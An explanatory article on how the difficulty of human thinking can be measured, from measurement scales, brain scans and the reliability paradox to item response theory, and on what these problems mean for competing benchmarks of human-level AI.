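# Measuring how hard human thinking is, and the dispute over brain-based benchmarks for human-level AI

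## What it would mean to measure how hard thinking is

The hardness of a mental task is how demanding it is for the person doing it. Psychologists and neuroscientists have proposed measuring it by the share of people who fail, the time or computation the task needs, the mental effort people put in, or their brain activity while they work. This matters to AI research because companies and their critics argue over whether AI systems have reached "human level", a claim that compares machines with human thinking. Some researchers also compare AI systems directly with brain recordings, and they disagree about what this can establish.

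Even one multiplication problem shows most of the difficulties in measuring how hard thinking is. Suppose that Ana and Ben each work out 17 × 24 in their heads. Ana splits 24 into 20 and 4, gets 340 and then 68, and adds them to make 408. Ben multiplies 17 by 25 instead, getting 425 by thinking of seventeen quarters as $4.25, and then subtracts 17 to get 408. A test that marks only the answers would give them the same score. But Ana had to keep 340 in mind while she worked out 68, and Ben had to subtract where Ana added. Their times may differ, one of them may find the problem a strain and the other not, and a scanner might pick up different activity in their brains.

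In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman uses this same problem, 17 × 24, as his prototype of slow, effortful thought. He describes the burden of holding the intermediate result in memory, the rising heart rate, and the pupils that widen during the work and shrink back once the person finds the answer or gives up. He also tells his readers that they could not be certain the answer isn't 568 without spending some time on the problem. In *Why 17 × 24 isn't 568*, a post on the blog Flying Colours Maths, a reader named Alice objects that she would be certain. The product has to be near 20 × 20, or 400, which is far from 568.

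So "hardness" might refer to the number of steps, the time taken, the strain felt or the brain activity, or to a property of the sum that Ana, Ben and Alice all faced. A sum can be hard in one of these senses but not in another, so measuring one does not necessarily measure the others.

### Difficulty, ability, effort and brain activity

Difficulty is a property of a task, and researchers usually infer it from how a group of people performs. For example, *Individual Differences in Math Ability Determine Neurocognitive Processing of Arithmetic Complexity* notes that people take longer and make more errors when they multiply larger numbers. *AI Evaluation* (2014) defines a cognitive ability as a property of individuals that allows them to perform well across a range of information-processing tasks. Difficulty and ability are easy to confuse because every observation reflects both. If Ben takes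 forty seconds to work out 17 × 24, the problem may be difficult or Ben may be poor at arithmetic, and we can't tell which from one timing. Added complexity also affects some people more than others, since those who already struggle with simple arithmetic have even more trouble with the complex kind. A description of how difficult 17 × 24 is would therefore be incomplete without specifying for whom.

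Effort is what a person puts in on a given occasion. *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort* defines it as the mobilisation of resources for carrying out an action, and treats performance as only the outcome. Someone who abandons 17 × 24 after two seconds has put very little effort into a problem that was very hard for them. Someone else might strain over 7 × 4 because a prize depends on it. Psychologists therefore distinguish the effort a task required of a person from the effort the person chose to invest, as *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* explains. People can report on both, and according to the research behind *Metacognitive Ratings on Cognitive Tasks*, their ratings of how difficult a task was do not simply match their ratings of how hard they tried.

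In one family of theories, the demands of a task and a person's capacity set the limits of what is possible, and effort determines performance within those limits. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Physical and Cognitive Effort* (Hack, Halperin and Wolff, 2026) gives the example of a cyclist who can hold 300 watts for an hour and needs 270 to beat a colleague. The power she actually produces depends on her effort. Cycling is an easy case because a power meter gives a fair estimate of capacity. The paper warns that a person's true capacity is difficult and sometimes impossible to determine, since it shifts with learning and fatigue, and that performance does not always reflect effort. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of effort or found a universal marker of it.

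Brain activity accompanies hard thinking but is not the same thing as difficulty, and an increase in difficulty can change it differently in different groups of people. Most people find 9 × 8 harder than 2 × 3. *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries* compared how brain activity changed between small and large multiplications in adults who had gone to school in China and in the United States. The change was greater among the Chinese participants in regions that handle the sounds of language, and greater among the Americans in a region that earlier work links to calculation procedures. A plausible explanation is that the Chinese participants relied more on tables they had learned by recitation.

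### What "quantify" demands

Kahneman's sum is harder than 7 × 4, but asking whether it is twice as hard makes sense only if difficulty is measured on a particular kind of scale. The standard terms for scales come from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, who distinguished four levels of measurement in a 1946 article in *Science*, according to CUNY's *Levels of Measurement*. His nominal scales only label things, as the numbers on football shirts do, but the other three matter here.

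An ordinal scale gives only a ranking. One of Stevens's examples was the hardness of minerals. A mineral ranks above those it can scratch, but its rank doesn't show how much harder it is. His table, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, also lists raw scores as ordinal. On an interval scale, differences have meaning too. The difference between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius is the same as the difference between 20 and 30. But 20 °C is not twice as warm as 10 °C, because zero is only the freezing point of water. In kelvin, which start from absolute zero, the same two temperatures are about 283 and 293, so the warmer one is about 3.5% higher. Kelvin form a ratio scale, on which statements like "twice as much" make sense. According to *Introductory Statistics*, a score of 30 means twice as much of an attribute as a score of 15 only if zero means none of the attribute.

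The difference also shows in how freely someone could change the numbers without losing information. Suppose a psychologist scores the hardness, *h*, of three sums as 1, 2 and 4.

- If the scale is ordinal, any transformation that keeps the order will do. Squaring the scores gives 1, 4 and 16, which rank the sums identically. But the second sum has gone from twice as hard as the first to four times as hard, so "twice" never meant anything.
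- If the scale is interval, only changes of the form *ah* + *b*, with *a* positive, are harmless. These preserve comparisons between differences: the gap between the second and third sums stays double the gap between the first and second.
- If the scale is ratio, only multiplication by a positive constant is harmless, as when someone converts metres to feet. Then ratios survive.

Time is measured on a ratio scale because it has a true zero, so twenty seconds is twice as long as ten. But a sum that takes twenty seconds isn't necessarily twice as hard as one that takes ten. That claim needs a separate argument connecting seconds to hardness. Pupil size needs one too. *Workload assessment for mental arithmetic tasks using the task-evoked pupillary response* reviews earlier experiments and reports that pupils typically widen more on more challenging tasks, including mental arithmetic. This supports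 ranking tasks by hardness, but it doesn't make a millimetre of pupil a unit of hardness. It also isn't obvious which task would have zero hardness. One of the closest candidates is 2 + 2, which Kahneman counts among the activities that need "little or no effort".

Statisticians have long disputed Stevens's scheme. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to using it to guide the design of statistical software, and complain that its users ignore both the original criticisms and decades of later work on data analysis. That dispute is about which methods an analyst may apply to which data, and it does not affect the narrower point that a ranking alone cannot justify calling something "twice as hard".

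People who write about AI fairly often treat intelligence as a quantity without first showing that it can be measured as one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written of the value of "linearly increasing intelligence". *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, published in the opinion newsletter Notes from the Circus, replies that the phrase means something only if intelligence sits on a scale where equal steps represent equal amounts of intelligence. This doesn't prove that no such scale exists, but anyone who uses the phrase needs to show that one does.

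### What a brain scan records

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) seems to offer a way around these problems because it records a signal inside the head while a person thinks. The signal follows the oxygen in the blood, so it is an indirect and rather slow measure of nerve activity. When nerve cells in a region become more active, fresh blood flows there over the next few seconds, and the change in oxygen slightly alters the magnetic signal that the scanner picks up. The scanner takes a reading every second or two from each small block of the brain, typically a few millimetres across. Hack and his co-authors also caution that such signals respond to behaviour and neural processes other than effort.

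A raw reading from one block means little by itself, so researchers have people do two tasks, or one task and a rest, and subtract the average signal in one condition from the average in the other. The difference is called the activation. A contrast map shows these differences across the whole brain, usually after a statistical test has removed those that chance could explain. To study Ana's multiplication, a researcher might subtract her signal while she only reads two numbers from her signal while she multiplies them. This should cancel what the two conditions share, such as seeing digits, and leave the part due to the calculation.

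What a brain activation map means depends on which conditions are compared. *Dissociating Arithmetic Operations in the Parietal Cortex* found stronger activation for subtraction than for multiplication in parietal areas, towards the top and back of the brain. When the same kinds of problems were sorted by how people said they had reached the answer, calculated answers produced stronger activation than remembered ones in much the same areas. The first map might therefore reflect something specific to subtraction, or it might arise because people know their times tables by heart but have to work subtractions out. *How are things adding up?* addressed this ambiguity by varying the operation and the complexity of the problems independently, and it attributes the neural differences between operations to general problem-solving strategies.

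The same ambiguity would affect Ana and Ben. If Ben's map showed more activation than Ana's, he might have found the sum harder, tried harder, or used a subtraction where she used an addition. Their maps might also differ even if they had taken identical steps, because brains vary from person to person.

### Constructs and construct validity

Effort and ability are constructs, properties that nobody observes directly but that a test or instrument is meant to measure. Another construct is working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information for a short time, which Ana uses to keep 340 in mind. A psychologist might try to measure it by giving people a page of multiplication problems like 17 × 24 and counting the correct answers. The psychologist observes the count, but it is a hypothesis that the count measures working memory. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports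 that hypothesis.

The evidence that a mental multiplication test measures working memory would be mixed at best. People who can hold more in mind should get more answers right, which would support the test. But someone who had memorised the 17 times table could score full marks while holding almost nothing in mind, and someone with an excellent working memory could fail for lack of practice at multiplication. A better test would vary how much people have to hold in mind while keeping the arithmetic easy, and researchers would check that its scores agree with those from quite different memory tasks.

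The psychologist Edwin Boring avoided the question of what intelligence tests measure when he wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test". This makes every intelligence test valid by definition, but it gives no basis for predicting how a person will do on anything else. The definition is therefore inadequate for most purposes, and certainly for AI, where people usually run a test to predict what a system will do outside it.

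### Why AI evaluation needs any of this

A claim that a system is "human-level" compares it with some people on some tasks, and it has no fixed meaning unless both are specified. People conclude little, for example, from the fact that a pocket calculator beats nearly everyone at 17 × 24.

The missing details matter most when the claim is large. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of human mental ability, had arrived. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

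Definitions of AGI differ in what they compare machines with. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The comparison is presumably with people who do that work for a living. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on a century of test results, and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. Each ability counts for 10% of an overall score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

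Both models are old now, but the zero shows how much the two definitions differ. A system that cannot store new memories cannot reach 100% on the test that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. It might still meet OpenAI's definition if employers found ways to work around the gap. Conversely, a system could match a well-educated adult on all ten abilities and still be worse at tax law than most tax lawyers.

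Even researchers who agree to use psychological tests set different thresholds for human-level performance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing a system with a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school, and reporting the percentage of that sample the system outperforms in each of ten mental faculties. One possible standard is to pass the sample's median in every faculty, and a far more demanding one is to reach its 99th percentile in every faculty.

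The two proposals also need different scales. A percentile uses only the order of the scores, so an ordinal scale is enough. A total that adds up ten abilities counts a point of memory the same as a point of mathematics, and reading a rise from 27% to 57% as an *amount* of progress requires something like an interval scale. Percentiles partly share this problem, because somebody has to combine several tasks into one score per faculty before ranking anyone. Burnell and colleagues leave the method open but mention one candidate, item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together.

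Difficulty enters their proposal in another way, because they want tasks that vary in difficulty for humans, including some that people find easy and machines find hard. Assembling such a set requires at least a rough ranking of tasks. Yet they deliberately judge only what a system accomplishes, not how. By that standard Ana and Ben are equals, and a machine that reached 408 by a third method would be their equal too.

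That may be all a benchmark needs, but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns in the Scientific American article that a machine that scores well on a human exam can't necessarily do what a person with the same score could do. This is a worry about construct validity. The evidence that an exam measures flexible reasoning comes from human test-takers, and it may not apply to a system that could have seen the answers in training.

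The central question therefore has two parts. The first is whether anyone can measure how hard a task is for people, and if so, on what kind of scale. The second is whether a benchmark for human-level AI needs such a measure, or a tested theory of how people think, to stop developers from raising scores without a matching gain in ability. It may be enough to give people and machines the same tasks and compare the results.

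## What counts as cognitive performance

Comparing people's and machines' results on the same tasks works only if the results reflect what we want to compare. Often they don't, even when everyone taking the test is human. Suppose Ana takes an arithmetic test, misreads the sign in 17 × 24 as a plus, and writes 41. The examiner correctly marks the answer wrong, even though Ana can multiply 17 by 24.

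### What people do and what they can do

Cognitive scientists would describe Ana's performance as poor and her competence as intact. Competence is an underlying capacity, and performance is how it shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s. It also cites the psychologist Chaz Firestone, who argued in 2020 that anyone comparing people with machines should respect the distinction.

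*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance and competence in a way that can apply to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Under these definitions, a system's score alone doesn't establish whether it has the competence.

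Much then depends on which conditions count as ideal. A misread sign has nothing to do with multiplication, so it's easy to discount. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* gives the more extreme example of blocking someone's view of a page, which doesn't show that they can't read. But suppose Ana reads the sign correctly and then forgets the 340 she was holding in mind. With pencil and paper she would have got the answer. Her lapse of memory is as irrelevant as the misread sign if the examiner wants to know whether she understands multiplication, but it should count if the examiner wants to know whether she can do sums in her head. So we have to specify which ability we mean, and which limitations are part of it, before we can say what someone's competence is.

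The same problem arises with language models. A base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, may be unable to answer in the format a test requires. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a case involving a false-belief test, which checks whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken. A model that fails the test in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the correct ending of the story than to the wrong one. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating these probabilities as the model's competence and its answers to prompts as its performance.

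Some researchers reject the distinction for language models. The same paper quotes the linguist Roni Katzir, who holds that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so its failures are failures of competence. The false-belief case counts against this, since the information needed for the right answer was apparently in the model. Katzir could reply that the model should also be able to use the required format, but that is a different ability from understanding false beliefs, and a single score would mix the two.

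Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction in only one direction. When a person fails, psychologists look for a distraction or a misunderstanding. Researchers look for a trick when a language model succeeds, but they rarely look for an obstacle when it fails. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for a related bias, the habit of judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a neural network while ignoring people's grammatical mistakes.

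The opposite danger is that an appeal to hidden competence can excuse any failure. The best safeguard is to remove the supposed obstacle and test again. If someone points out the sign to Ana, she should get 408. If a model failed because only the human participants received practice questions, giving it practice questions should raise its score. If the score doesn't rise, the lack of practice doesn't explain the failure.

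### What a right answer leaves open

A system can also get the right answers in a way the test's writer didn't expect. *A neural network walks into a lab* (Ma and Peters, 2020) describes neural networks that played Atari video games at or above human level. When experimenters shifted the objects on the screen by a few pixels, their performance collapsed. A person who had learned the game would barely notice such a change. The networks had evidently learned something tied to exact screen positions rather than learning about the objects. These networks are very old by AI standards, and their failure isn't evidence about current systems. But nobody could have discovered the shortcut from their scores on the original games.

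Ma and Peters point out that any task has many possible computational solutions, especially a simple task given to a large network. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes from the algorithm it uses. Ana and Ben compute the same product by different algorithms. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to a study of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people choose the missing piece of a visual pattern. The experimenters translated the shapes into digits so that language models could read them, and the models did about as well as people. But someone looking at the original pictures has to pick out the shapes, sizes and colours before looking for a rule, and the experimenters had already done that for the models by translating the pictures.

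Equal accuracy is weak evidence that models and people use the same processes. Shah and colleagues would look for stronger evidence by checking whether models and people make the same kinds of errors and do worse on the same items, and which changes to a model remove the resemblance. Even then, the mechanism people use may not be the only one that works. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that certain visual reasoning tasks might not require feedback connections, although earlier work had suggested that they did.

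Whether the process matters depends on what the score is for. A memorised table is enough for someone who only wants the answer to 17 × 24, but anyone who wants to infer that the system can also do 18 × 23 needs to know whether it used a table. Burnell and colleagues judge only outcomes, which lets them compare very different systems without favouring any mechanism, but they can't ignore process completely. If a system looks up a historical date on the internet, they say, the test no longer measures its memory, only its ability to search. They consider such cases difficult and would settle them test by test, giving people whatever tools the machines have.

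The disagreement is sharper over memory. Today's language models can't store new memories permanently, and developers often make up for this by having them take in a great deal of text at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" that hides a weakness. Burnell and colleagues want to measure how well a system keeps track of information over time, however it does so. They would have reason to give a good memory score to a system that reread a complete diary every morning and never forgot an appointment. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that this method takes a lot of computation and breaks down over weeks of accumulated material. If it does break down, a long enough test would expose the weakness without any rule about how the system must remember.

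### Why no score isolates one ability

Even if the examiner knew exactly how Ana reached her answer, her score would still reflect several abilities. She has to read the digits, remember that 17 × 2 is 34, keep 340 in mind, add, and stay attentive throughout. Every task draws on more than one ability, so no score measures only one. Psychologists call this the task impurity problem.

Hendrycks and colleagues score language models on ten kinds of mental speed, and GPT-5 got no points for seven of them. Several of those tests involve images or sound, which GPT-5 processed slowly, so the low score partly reflects how it handles them. GPT-5 coped with long texts much better than GPT-4 did, but the two models received the same score for textual working memory, and the improvement showed up under reading comprehension instead. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities they score are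 "deeply interdependent", and note that understanding a film takes hearing, vision and working memory together.

One remedy is to use several different tasks for each ability, so that the irrelevant demands of each partly cancel. Another is to use two versions of a task that differ only in the demand the researcher wants to study, and subtract one score from the other, which should remove everything the versions share. Psychologists have relied on subtraction for decades, but it has a drawback.

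### The reliability paradox

In the Stroop task, people respond to the ink colour of a word that names a colour. They take longer when the word *red* appears in blue ink than when it appears in red, and the difference is the Stroop effect. Subtracting one time from the other removes the person's general speed at recognising colours and pressing keys, which should leave the extra time needed to ignore the word. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) report in *The reliability paradox* that a project to repeat well-known experiments in many laboratories found the Stroop effect in every attempt.

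An effect can be this dependable and still be poor at telling people apart. Hedge and colleagues had groups of 50, 62 and 42 students do a set of classic tasks twice, three weeks apart, with seven tasks in all. They wanted to know whether the people with the largest effects in one session also had the largest in the other. Their measure was the intraclass correlation, which is the proportion of the total variance that comes from lasting differences between people:

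reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions)

By convention, a score of 0.6 is good and 0.8 is excellent. The Stroop effect scored 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in another. The flanker effect, which is the delay in judging an arrow's direction when the arrows around it point the other way, scored 0.40 and 0.57. The tendency to respond faster to small numbers with the left hand scored 0.22. One highly robust effect, the tendency to perceive a large letter faster than the small letters that compose it, scored 0. The same students' answers to a questionnaire about sensation seeking scored between 0.87 and 0.91, so the low scores weren't simply due to inconsistent students. The estimates are rough because the groups were small. The 95% interval around the Stroop figure of 0.60 runs from 0.31 to 0.78.

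An effect can be robust but unreliable as a measure of individuals, because small differences between people make the average effect easier to detect but make people harder to rank. Suppose that tasks A and B both slow people down by 80 milliseconds on average, and that the measurement error in each has a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. People's true slowing varies with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds on task A and 40 on task B. Ignoring changes between sessions, the reliability is 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2 for A and 1,600/(1,600 + 400) = 0.8 for B. But A's effect is easier to detect, because its average is about 3.6 times the standard deviation of the observed scores, compared with 1.8 times for B.

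The students' results show the same pattern. In the first group, the error in a person's flanker score was about 15 milliseconds, compared with 21 for Stroop. The flanker task was more precise but ranked people less reliably, because they differed less on it. Subtraction lowers reliability further because it removes much of the variation between people but leaves the error. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* discusses the further possibility that tasks became classics partly because people vary so little on them.

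Low reliability also makes abilities look less related than they are. If two tasks have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, even a perfect correlation between the underlying abilities would appear as about 0.49. Hedge and colleagues estimated what their correlations would be without this effect. The correlation between two tests of stopping a response rose from 0.52 to 0.90, but the one between the Stroop and flanker effects rose only from 0.14 to 0.25, and some others were negative. Unreliability therefore probably doesn't fully explain why tasks that supposedly measure the same self-control don't correlate strongly. Task impurity is a plausible explanation for the rest.

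*Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports that modified decision-conflict tasks gave reliable estimates for individuals in fewer than 100 trials each. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, based on more than 250 participants, reports that reliability improves with more trials and that measuring a stable trait may take more than one session. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* shows that unreliable tasks also make differences between groups look smaller, so comparing groups doesn't avoid the problem.

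Noise spreads out human scores, so a machine's percentile among people partly depends on how noisy the task is. Suppose a task has a reliability of 0.4 and abilities follow a bell curve. A system whose true level exceeds that of nearly 98% of people would land at only about the 90th percentile of observed human scores, even if its own level were known exactly.

### Two attempts to cover everything

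A claim about general intelligence needs a list of the abilities that count. The two most developed lists for AI, by Burnell and colleagues and by Hendrycks and colleagues, each have ten entries but differ considerably.

Burnell and colleagues drew their list of ten faculties from research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, including experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of these. The list is a hypothesis about what a highly general and capable system needs, and they expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some things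 that most people can do.

Their protocol has three stages. First, evaluators give a system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate particular abilities, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private so that no system can train on them. An independent party should check the tasks and results. Second, a representative sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Third, evaluators plot the system's position in the human distribution for each faculty, with an estimate of the uncertainty.

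Most of this is still a plan. Burnell and colleagues find existing tests inadequate, and in March 2026 they announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists built by factor analysis. The psychologists gave many people many tests, calculated how strongly each pair of tests correlated, and looked for a smaller number of factors that could account for the correlations. For instance, if people who do well at one number puzzle tend to do well at others, those puzzles may share a factor. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the resulting model as having three levels, with general intelligence at the top, 16 broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and more than 80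 narrow abilities at the bottom.

To apply the model to machines, Hendrycks and colleagues left out six of the broad abilities, mostly those involving movement or senses such as smell and touch, and split long-term memory into storage and retrieval. Within each domain, they divided the 10 points among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and understanding other minds 2 each, and planning and adapting to unstated rules 1 each.

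| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Evaluate an integral | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
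| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a rotated shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

These totals are approximate, because the definition specifies tasks but no fixed set of questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach different estimates. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) quotes an earlier figure of 58% for GPT-5. The choice of weights affects the totals more, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 20% of the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 51%.

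*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* also objects to adding up the domains, because a total lets strength in one make up for the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues had already raised this problem, writing that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total, which is a good way to report results but makes the total rather less useful.

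The two lists differ on what belongs to general intelligence. Speed is a tenth of the total for Hendrycks and colleagues. Burnell and colleagues omit it because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they still want evaluators to measure it. They count social cognition as one of their ten faculties, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give understanding other minds 2 points out of 100 and spread other social skills across several domains. Hendrycks and colleagues have no separate domain for attention or metacognition, and Burnell and colleagues don't count mathematics as a faculty. Both groups drew on decades of research on people, so that research evidently doesn't establish a single list.

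### From abilities to processes

Hendrycks and colleagues call the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model the most empirically validated model of human cognition, although they also direct readers to its critics. The evidence for the model most directly shows that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on certain others. It doesn't show how they worked out their answers. Two people could have the same mathematics score while one calculates as Ana does and the other as Ben does.

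More fundamentally, a factor model can't supply a theory of processes because factor analysis works from differences between people. A process that runs almost identically in everyone barely affects its results. The Stroop effect comes close to this, since nearly everyone finds it hard to ignore a printed word, and people differ too little in this difficulty for it to contribute much to correlations with other tests. A theory of how people think would have to include many such facts.

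*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) reviews some evidence on whether categories derived from people also apply to machines. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 language models on 12 tests and found that models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, as people do. They also found a strong general factor, but the four narrower factors beneath it had no clear interpretation. So the general factor at the top of the human hierarchy seems to have a counterpart in machines, but the middle level, from which Hendrycks and colleagues take their domains, may not.

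Even the general factor may not be stable. Reynolds cites an analysis by Krakauer (2026) of four benchmarks, in which a single dimension accounted for 92% of the variation between models in 2023 and 2024. The figure dropped to 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer regards the result as preliminary, and notes that four benchmarks are too few to confirm statistically that a second dimension exists. Reynolds also cites Jung and colleagues (2026), who ranked language models by their scores on psychological tests designed for people and found that the ranking didn't match how the models behaved on related tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Because measures of attitudes are not tests of ability, this is only indirect evidence against the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues.

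Burnell and colleagues concede much of the objection in advance. They don't claim their account of cognition is definitive, and they think that some aspects of human thinking are probably irrelevant to machines and that machines probably have processes people lack. For example, language models take in text directly, whereas people need a sense such as sight or touch to read it. They also say researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

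*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits Hendrycks and colleagues with taking their domains from a theory that predates the dispute about AI, because nobody can then quietly drop a domain after seeing a system fail it. The tests and weights were chosen later and don't have this protection. The paper also notes that the definition leaves open whether a system must show an ability unprompted or only when asked, which is the problem of competence and performance again.

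Reynolds similarly accepts that the human categories can help evaluators cover a wide range of tasks, even if machine abilities don't divide the same way. A zero for memory storage is informative whatever the right theory of memory is. High scores are harder to interpret. A system that does well in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning might have a general ability, or several narrow ones that each depend on familiar question formats or on overlap with its training data. Reynolds argues that adding domains doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Evaluators can distinguish between them by changing the conditions that a narrow ability would depend on, as shifting the objects on the screen did for the Atari networks.

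## Hardness as the share of people who fail

The oldest measure of a question's difficulty is the share of people who get it wrong. If 70 out of 100 people get 17 × 24 wrong and 10 get 7 × 4 wrong, 17 × 24 is the harder problem for that group. Psychologists usually report the share who answer correctly instead, and they call each question on a test an item.

The share of people who fail a multiplication problem is easy to measure without a theory of how people multiply. But it also depends on who takes the test, since 70% of ten-year-olds and 5% of accountants might fail the same problem.

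### Separating the question from the people

Item response theory, mentioned earlier as a way to combine tasks into one score, tries to separate the difficulty of the items from the ability of the people. A widely used version has the formula

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

- P is the probability that a particular person answers a particular item correctly.
- θ (theta) is the person's ability.
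- *b* is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. Someone whose ability equals *b* has a 50% chance.
- *a* is the item's discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes *b*.
- exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

Suppose *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 for 17 × 24. For a person at θ = 0, the exponent is −1 × (0 − 1) = 1, so P = 1/(1 + 2.718), or about 27%. For a person at θ = 2, the exponent is −1, so P = 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%.

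The same item can therefore have very different success rates while *b* stays the same. About 30% of a group would solve this one if the group's abilities followed a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and about 70% would if the curve were centred on 2. Researchers estimate *a*, *b* and θ by giving many people many items and searching for the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. If two groups answer some of the same items, researchers can put both groups on one scale.

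Someone with very little ability can still guess the right answer on a multiple-choice test. The usual solution is to add another number, a minimum chance of success. With four options, the chance of success then falls towards roughly 25%, rather than zero, as ability decreases.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, because the formula uses only the product *a*(θ − *b*). The predictions stay the same if every ability and difficulty rises by 10, or if they all double while every *a* halves. Researchers usually set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, but they could equally choose 500 and 100, as the international school test PISA originally did. Two items with difficulties of 1 and 2 would then have difficulties of 600 and 700. "Twice as hard" therefore has no meaning on this scale, because the second item's difficulty is double the first's under one choice and only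 17% higher under the other.

Some comparisons are still valid. If both items have *a* = 1, anyone's odds of solving the first are about 2.7 times their odds of solving the second. Someone could call one item "twice as hard" as another when everyone's odds of solving it are half as high, but that would be a new definition rather than a discovery about hardness.

Even this definition fails if the items differ in discrimination. Suppose a puzzle has *a* = 3 and *b* = 1.2. A person at θ = 0 has a 27% chance of solving 17 × 24 and a 3% chance of solving the puzzle. For a person at θ = 2, the chances are 73% and 92%. The puzzle is harder than the multiplication for the first person but easier for the second, so the two items have no single order of hardness, even though the puzzle has the higher *b*.

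### Whether ability is a quantity at all

The psychologist Joel Michell thinks the problem is more basic than the choice of zero and unit. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), he argues that whether a psychological attribute is a quantity is an empirical question, and that psychologists have mostly assumed the answer without testing it. Length is a quantity because lengths add up. Two rods laid end to end are as long as the sum of their lengths. Nobody can combine Ana's ability with Ben's in this way. Abilities may have only an order, like the hardness of minerals, but an item response model would still assign sizes to the gaps between them. Michell calls psychometrics pathological because it treats the hypothesis that these attributes are quantities as settled. He argues that Stevens's definition of measurement as assigning numbers according to a rule contributed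 to this, because it leaves nothing to test.

A theory that Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964 provides a test that needs only rankings. In a table with a row for each person and a column for each item, each cell holds that person's chance of success on that item. If that chance rises with the total of a number for the person and a number for the item, the items must rank in the same order in every row. The sum and the puzzle fail this test. Larger tables must also pass further tests of the same general type.

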